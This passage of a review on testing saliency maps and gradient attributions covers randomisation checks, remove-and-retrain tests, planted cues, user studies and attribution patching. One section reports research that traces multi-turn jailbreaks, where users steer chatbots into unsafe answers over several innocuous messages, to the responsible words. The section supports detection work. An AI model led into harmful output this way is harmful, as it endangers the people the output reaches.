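where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of ReLUs around them and therefore the same derivative. At an edge the pattern changes, so a line can appear in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks. A map that neatly traces an object is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to recognise it.

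### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images rather than the method. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network has to use it and a random network also responds to it. The correct maps for the two networks could then be nearly the same.

In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and what the test images contain. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging over the tasks t that an image x could belong to:

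effect of training on the map = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. On this view, Adebayo and colleagues measured only the terms for ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the image from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves.
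- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two came from a group of classes that the network had to name, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

In the examples shown, the guided backpropagation maps of trained and random networks now clearly differ. In the last two tasks, the trained network's map also marks the correct object, while the random network's marks both. The plain gradient does equally well, so the test is no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

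These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They don't overturn the original result for ordinary classifiers, where guided maps still look much the same whether or not the network has been trained. The experiments also rely on visual inspection of example images, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

Whether a saliency method passes also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied one saliency method to several object-detection networks, and one of the networks failed the weight test.

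### Letting the classes compete

Gupta and Arora found a simple way to make gradient times input pass the randomisation tests. They compute its map for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. All its other scores become zero. For example, if a pixel scores 2 for the chosen class, it keeps that score when two other classes score 1 and −1, but its score becomes zero when they score 3 and −1.

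With random weights, each of k classes has a 1/k chance of having the highest score at a pixel and a 1/k chance of having the lowest. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, about 998 pixels in 1,000 are therefore blank in the chosen class's map. Gupta and Arora count only the highest scores, which gives 999. In a trained network, the chosen class's overall score is often two to four times that of the others. Its pixel scores must add up to roughly that larger number, so it keeps more pixels and the map remains recognisable.

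The experiments matched this prediction. On VGG-19, the gradient times input map with competition went almost blank even when only the last layer was randomised, while the ordinary map still showed a bird. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps. In a test with a network trained on shuffled labels, competition removed the outline of a digit.

A blank map is reasonable for a random network, which has learned nothing to explain. But the competition step produces that blank map whether or not it keeps the right pixels in a trained network. Gupta and Arora judged the trained network's maps by eye and found them about as good as those made without competition. A method that failed the randomisation test can therefore be changed to pass it without any evidence that it explains trained networks better.

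### Noisy maps pass easily

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the weight test and removal tests rank methods differently. In their removal test, they covered the highest-scoring regions of images with blurred patches and measured how much the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the weight test.

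They trace part of the disagreement to the similarity measures. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. Let both variances be 0.1 and C be 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.08, the factor is 0.80. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor falls to 0.004. Since the weight test rewards low similarity, pure noise gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may do well partly for this reason.

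### Randomising from the top leaves much intact

Binder and colleagues also point out that cascading randomisation changes the network less than it seems until it reaches the lowest layers. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. When they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the face of the person holding it, and left the lake unmarked.

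Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. For example, a unit with random weights might receive two groups with the same number of activations, where those in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. The map was right to change so little, because the network's behaviour had barely changed either. The test would have given a better score to a method that produced a very different map, even though that map would have described the network less accurately.

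Binder and colleagues accept that a saliency map should depend on the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights changes the map, but that it should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the weight test in two ways. The first version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing networks, so that a method gains less from having noisy maps. It also randomises the layers nearest the input first, which destroys the early features before the later ones. Averaging made the maps of gradient-based methods much more alike before and after randomisation, but barely changed those of guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18,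 so this kind of noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

The second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates their entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise after all the weights have become random:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A random network should give a less orderly map, so this version of the test scores the relative rise in disorder. A rise from 2 to 2.5 gives 0.25. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. No method did best on every task, and in some settings a map of random numbers ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by small margins.

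Entropy is also insensitive to some changes in the map, because it doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the change in entropy would be zero.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 16 combinations of networks, data and methods, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69 and the entropy version 0.55 to 0.74. They found that every method's saliency maps changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so even guided backpropagation passes if any change counts.

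### Transformers

Researchers still use the original test, now often on transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many recent image classifiers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) report that cascading randomisation changes their maps, and take this as support for the maps. The last two papers judge the change by eye.

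The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the researcher compares the maps. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomised a small transformer for medical images and compared the maps from before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. The similarity was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.96 for the network's built-in map. By this measure the built-in map seemed to fail the test because it barely changed, but its top tenth of pixels overlapped with the original top tenth by only 11%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity can be high for two smooth maps with only positive scores even when their top pixels differ. For example, maps with the scores 10, 11, 9 and 9, 10, 11 have a similarity of 0.99. The test used only four images from each of seven datasets.

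*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations as well as the maps. It treats an LRP-type method as a set of routes from the output back to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures how far the probabilities differ between two networks. After full randomisation of ViT-B/16, a standard image transformer, the routes differed about as much as they do between two random networks. But the maps still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals, the highest of all the methods tested. Adding up the routes into one score per pixel hid much of the change in the calculation. The paper acknowledges that this is still a failure for a user who sees only the map.

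Summary scores for other tools can hide differences in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, features from random models got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. But the random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features became more complex in later layers.

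### What a pass or a failure means

If the saliency maps for a set of images stay almost the same when every weight is random, they can't help a user find out what the network learned. The maps may still be accurate, as when a digit is the only thing in the picture, but the user would have learned just as much from an untrained network. If the maps stay almost the same when only some layers are randomised, that is weaker evidence against them, because the network's behaviour may not have changed much either. A user can check this first by comparing the network's outputs before and after randomisation.

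Passing the tests shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program could use the weights only to seed a random-number generator and draw a map from its output. Any change in the weights would give a completely different map, so the program would pass both tests while explaining nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes beating a random network as "a low bar". Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper suggests adding less extreme comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the network. For example, if the fully trained network and a half-trained copy give the same map, the map can't explain anything the network learned in the second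 half of its training.

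## Tests of saliency maps against known answers and with human users

Randomisation tests can't show whether a saliency map marks the right pixels, so researchers use other tests for that. Some remove the pixels that a map scores highest and retrain the network. Others build images in which they already know what matters, or give people the maps to use in a task.

### Removing pixels and retraining

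One way to test a saliency map is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy falls, but accuracy may also fall because the network was never trained on images with pixels removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way classified 63.53% of them correctly. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with altered images, not from lost information.

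Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A saliency method scores better when accuracy is lower after its top-ranked features are removed. To check this procedure, Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

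On ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels removed, the new networks had these accuracies:

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 |

The three best-known methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. Averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement, because ordinary SmoothGrad averages the gradients without squaring them and did worse than the plain gradient on Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photographs. Removing the pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02%, compared with 56.08% for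 the plain gradient and 38.12% for random removal.

The poor result for the plain gradient is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score. They therefore removed pixels with large negative derivatives among the last, even though the network is very sensitive to them. Ranking by the squared score, which gives the same order as the absolute value, put all three methods only slightly ahead of random removal, which is weak support for using them. The original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values, so the squared version is a fairer test of those maps.

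Another group found a similar split on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were removed according to integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smooth maps. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised their score to about the same level.

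### What retraining confuses

The map explains the original network, but the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak and the map correctly marks the beak. After the beak is removed from the images, a retrained network can learn to use the tail instead and remain accurate. Hooker and colleagues accept that such redundancy can hide that a map is correct, but they expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant pixels are removed.

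The new network can also learn from the holes. For example, if the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a good map marks the object. Removing the object leaves a hole on the same side, and the new network can learn the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells you about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

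I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side largely determines the accuracy after retraining. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the removed areas. The third would offset the second, but it is zero if a network can tell exactly which pixels are missing, and a network nearly can when the missing pixels all have the same colour.

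Rong and colleagues found that masks can leak a lot of information about an image's class. A network trained on one method's masks for CIFAR-10, without any pixel values, classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

To make the holes harder to see, they fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones, and add a little noise. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, they solve the equations for all of them together.

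Filling in the removed pixels better changed which methods ranked highest. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a single fill colour and 0.61 with the better filling. Among four variants of integrated gradients, the one averaged with SmoothGrad was worst in one order and best in the other when a single colour was used, but best in both with the better filling. This makes it hard to trust SmoothGrad's poor results in the original ROAR experiments.

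Retraining also became nearly unnecessary. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the new test ROAD, for remove and debias. It took 33 seconds per method instead of 65 minutes.

Both tests also favour maps that mark solid areas, and better filling doesn't solve this. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels that use no information about any network. With 90% of each bird photograph removed, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% if they formed one random rectangle. This is because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but can't reconstruct a whole bird that way.

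They then blurred the maps from various methods before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across methods, the smoothness of the masks alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

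Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which have the best results in the table above, tended to remove whole objects, whereas other methods removed scattered pixels. Finding whole objects may well be a real achievement, but these results are in some doubt because ROAR can't separate the effect of finding the right region from the effect of removing a solid block of pixels.

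Song and colleagues also prove that a map carrying no information about the network can get a better ROAR score than an accurate map. In a simplified version, each image has two pixels and the label equals the first, but a badly trained network uses only the second. An accurate map therefore marks the second pixel. When that pixel is removed, the retrained network can still predict the label perfectly from the first, so the map gets the worst possible score. A map that always marks the first pixel, regardless of the network, gets the best score. ROAR favors maps that mark the pixels most useful for predicting the label, which may not be the pixels a particular network uses.

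Finally, ROAR gives a method one score for a whole dataset. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that this score doesn't show whether any single map is accurate, which someone relying on a single decision needs to know. They studied removal tests that score single maps without retraining, and found that these could be statistically unreliable and didn't all measure the same thing.

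### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test the plain gradient more directly. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the derivative and trained one network on only the top k% of each image and another on only the bottom k%. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

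A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

For fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers but little different from random on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. Results were much better for networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Their large gradients marked the more useful pixels, and the advantage grew with the size of the alterations.

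Since the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels can form differently shaped masks, DiffROAR may share some of ROAR's problems. Shah and colleagues therefore also built BlockMNIST, a dataset with a known answer. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they were using the digit.

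The gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks of the image, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the maps of ordinary networks also marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gradient for one image "leaks" features that matter in other images, because it marks the places where a digit could have been.

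They prove this for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. In a small version, each input has ten positions. One of the first five holds a signal of 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine hold zero. After training, the network's gradient can have the same size at all of the first five positions and be zero at the last five. The gradient then shows where signals can occur, but not where the signal is in a given input.

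This gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since a signal in any of the five positions would change the output, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of contribution. In the ten-position example, gradient times input would give the right answer because the four empty positions hold zero. That wouldn't necessarily work for BlockMNIST, where the other block isn't empty.

### Pasted objects and hidden cues

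In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good saliency method should therefore give a pasted dog a much higher score in the object network than in the scene network.

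Of the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks in the scores it gave the dog. Guided backpropagation gave the dog similar scores in both, much as it had produced similar maps for trained networks and networks with random weights.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was to the model. When it appeared only in pictures of bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on those pictures from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in every kind of scene, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in usefulness, while the guided backpropagation maps showed the dog's outline throughout.

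In a further test, they used an optimiser to adjust a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene had almost no effect on any of the network's outputs. They then counted how often adding the dog changed the average score of the region it covered by more than 10%. Apart from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most methods gave the region a much higher score with the dog in over 80% of the images. This is a practical problem because a person who sees the dog brightly marked will assume that it mattered.

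The results may understate the accuracy of integrated gradients. The dog had no net effect, but some of its pixels could have raised the output while others lowered it, and Yang and Kim counted only positive scores. The tests also look only for false positives, as Yang and Kim acknowledge, so a map that gave every pixel the same score whatever the image would pass the test with the useless dog. The plain gradient did well on that test but much less well at distinguishing the object network from the scene network.

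In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing datasets so they would know which features a model had to use. They tested saliency maps and two kinds of explanation used for text, and found deficiencies in all three. They recommend that new methods pass such a test before anyone relies on them.

The researcher in these experiments knows where to look, but people who check a real network for spurious cues usually don't. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted cues and tested whether explanations would reveal the cues to someone who didn't already know them. The methods were ineffective, especially for cues such as a blurred background, which has no object for a map to outline. Saliency maps also sometimes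 suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

Passing a planted-cue test is only modest evidence for a method, because real networks combine many overlapping cues that are harder to separate than a dog pasted into an image. Failing is more informative because, as Yang and Kim argue, a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one too.

### Finding the words that led to an unsafe answer

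In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) applied the same idea to language models. Some users get a chatbot to give a harmful answer by leading up to it over several messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. The experiment tried to identify which of the user's words were responsible.

To get the known answers, they replaced a passage with neutral text, replayed the conversation with the user's other messages unchanged, and had another model rate how unsafe the new replies were on a scale from 0 to 1. They labelled the passage as strong evidence if the rating fell by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it fell by 0.25 to 0.40.

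They then trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to find such passages and compared it with integrated gradients and gradient times input. Both gradient methods used the derivatives of the chatbot, either Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-32B, to explain the log-probability of its first unsafe reply. Integrated gradients used 32 steps from a baseline of all-zero embeddings.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was one measure of how well each method picked out the responsible text. It is the probability that a randomly chosen responsible character scores higher than a randomly chosen character from the rest of the text, with ties counting as half. If two responsible characters score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score 0.5 and 0.1, the responsible character scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

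| Method | AUROC for characters (%) | Responsible message ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| Gradient times input | 51.7 | 71.6 |

Within the tested passages, the gradient methods were barely better than guessing. The study's main comparison of the three methods used average precision, which makes this hard to see. Integrated gradients scored 82.5%, but a random ranking would have scored about 82.4%, because that was the share of characters labelled as responsible.

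The comparison is limited because MTAG-Probe learned from thousands of labels of the same kind as those in the test, while the gradient methods had no training for the task. Its success shows that a model can learn to recognise the passages responsible for a reply, but not that it better explains how the chatbot computed that reply.

The gradients also concern the probability of one particular reply, while the labels depend on whether the chatbot still gives any unsafe answer after the change. Removing a passage might make that reply much less likely but lead the chatbot to give an equally harmful one instead. Subramanian and colleagues add that gradients can miss an effect that is spread across a passage or that saturates.

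The scoring may also put gradients at a disadvantage. It counts every character in a responsible passage as positive, including those in filler words, whereas gradient scores can vary a lot from one token to the next. Only about 2,700 of the 15,203 characters were negative, and they came from at most 99 conversations, so the result is based on a fairly small set of comparisons.

Gradient times input ranked a responsible message first in 71.6% of conversations, not far behind the trained model. Someone reviewing a long conversation could use it to choose which message to read first, but shouldn't trust it to highlight the right words.

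### When people use the maps

Even an accurate map may not help the person who looks at it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this with 1,150 participants. Some studied images along with a network's predictions and saliency maps, while a control group studied only the images and predictions. Both groups then had to predict the network's output for new images without seeing any maps. If people learn how the network works from the maps, those who studied them should predict better.

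The benefit depended on the task. Maps helped when a network distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, and when it classified leaves by details that most people wouldn't know to look for. They didn't help with two kinds of fox from ImageNet. One plausible reason is that a map shows which part of the image the network used, but not which features it used there. People who assumed that the network used the animal learn something when the map highlights the background, but people who already expect it to use the fox's face learn little from a bright patch there.

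Colin and colleagues also found that standard automatic scores of a map's faithfulness poorly predicted how much the map helped people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had already reached the same conclusion in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (2021). In their experiment, saliency maps helped people classify images no more than similar training images did. At telling dog breeds apart, people working with a network and its maps did worse than the network alone.

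Saliency maps can also make people trust a model's predictions too much. *HIVE* (2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made participants more inclined to believe predictions, even wrong ones, and participants couldn't reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

A user study tests the saliency map, the task and the person together. If people do badly, the map may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to interpret. User studies are therefore better evidence about whether to show people a map than about whether the map describes the network accurately.

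### Medical images

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. One measure was intersection over union, the area the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or one third. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines to show how well people agree.

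Grad-CAM was the best of the seven methods overall, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, as one would expect from Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

A map that matches the outline poorly can still be accurate, because the outline shows where the disease is and the network may have used something else. If a network detects a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, an accurate map will mark the tube and get a low score. A low score on the benchmark therefore doesn't reveal whether the map or the network is at fault. But the benchmark shows that a doctor shouldn't use these maps to find the edges of an abnormality.

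In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The doctors worked without help, with a network's predicted grades, or with both the grades and heat maps from integrated gradients. With both, they were more accurate than without help on patients with the disease, but less accurate on patients without it. In most cases, adding the heat maps was no better than showing the grades alone. A heat map marks something even on a healthy eye, which may have led some doctors to see disease where there was none.

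## Gradient estimates compared with actual interventions

A researcher can check a gradient score inside a network by changing the activation or weight it describes, running the network again and comparing the measured effect with the estimate. Levin and colleagues did this by switching off filters. These checks show how well gradients predict the effect of a single change, and whether those predictions still hold when the researcher makes many changes together.

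### Patching one activation

Setting an activation to zero can put a network in a state that no real input produces. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with its value from another prompt. Suppose a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on a second prompt with the names changed, saves one activation, inserts it into the run on the first prompt and recomputes everything that depends on it. Let a be the activation on the first prompt, a′ its value on the second, and M a measure of the answer, such as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Then

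effect of patching = M(a′) − M(a)

Every activation needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

If a′ is zero, this is the first-order estimate of removal, and like that estimate it can be inaccurate for large changes. For example, if M(a) = ln(1 + a) and a = 0 on the first prompt, the slope there is 1. The estimate for a′ = 0.1 is then 0.1, close to the true effect of 0.095, but for a′ = 3 the estimate is 3 and the true effect is only 1.39.

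### A weak correlation and a good circuit

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compares gradient estimates with measured effects for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. On a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions, the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

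Syed and colleagues found that the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, and took it as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. This probably reads too much into the slope, which in ordinary regression is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so two equally spread sets of numbers would give a slope of about 0.52 through scatter alone. Some estimates were clearly too large, though. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activations of the most overestimated edges towards their new values, the effect levelled off, as ln(1 + a) does.

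The same estimates were good at finding circuits, the sets of edges that carry out a task. Syed and colleagues ranked edges by the absolute value of the estimate, kept the highest, and compared them with circuits researchers had already worked out for three tasks. On two tasks, this ranking did better than ACDC, an automated method that patches edges and removes those with little effect. ACDC did better on the third.

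Estimates that correlate weakly with true effects can still produce good circuits, because finding a circuit only requires putting the right edges above a cutoff. Suppose four edges have true effects of 3, 1, 0 and 0 and estimates of 2, 6, 0 and 0. R² is only 0.11, but the top two edges are the same by either measure. Real estimates also separated the edges fairly well. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25. However, the known circuits are imperfect, so matching them doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

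A poor choice of M, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, can make every estimate zero. This divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. Before patching it is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the difference between two answers' scores. They recommend using the gradient estimates to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest. On the documentation task, this worked better than gradients alone.

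### Effects that the gradient misses

Patching the highest-scoring activations shows which of them have little real effect. But activations with a large effect and a tiny estimate are missed because they are never patched. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives.

One case is saturated attention. A transformer's attention heads control how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. A head compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its share follows the logistic function of its score. When the score falls from 6 to −2, the share falls from nearly 1 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.02.

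The correction computes the new shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimate = (new shares − old shares) · ∂M/∂shares

Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two more forward passes. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, it removed many of the false negatives among attention activations.

The other cause is cancellation. An activation can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, leaves a total of 0.01, ten times too small. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. For two of the worst misses that this corrected, the direct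 effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. A third activation had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

After patching the top candidates, they also patch random groups of the remaining activations to estimate how large an effect they could still have missed.

### Adding curvature

The attention correction applies only to the step immediately after the patched query or key. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to later nonlinearities. Their correction adds the second-order term, ½·δᵀHδ, to the estimate. Here δ = a′ − a, and H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, which cover everything between the activation and the output. When they used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

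They compute δᵀHδ without building H. One backward pass gives the gradient g, and a second differentiates g·δ to give Hδ, which they multiply by δᵀ. For large changes, they divide the patch into K steps and recompute both derivatives at each step. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

With M(a) = ln(1 + a) and a = 0, the estimates are:

| New value of a | True effect | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
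|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 1.31 |

For the larger change, a single correction overshoots so far that it gets the sign wrong. Zhang and Wang saw something similar in one language model. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
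|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction helped much less when the models had to recall facts. On the Gemma task, integrated gradients with ten steps along the same path left an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so with enough steps it must give the exact effect of the patch. The similarly large errors from the two methods therefore suggest another source, such as a mismatch between the path the gradients follow and the patch the experiment measures.

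Better estimates can change which components look important. One attention head in GPT-2, known for detecting repeated words, ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the first-order estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. It ranked 12th by the corrected estimate.

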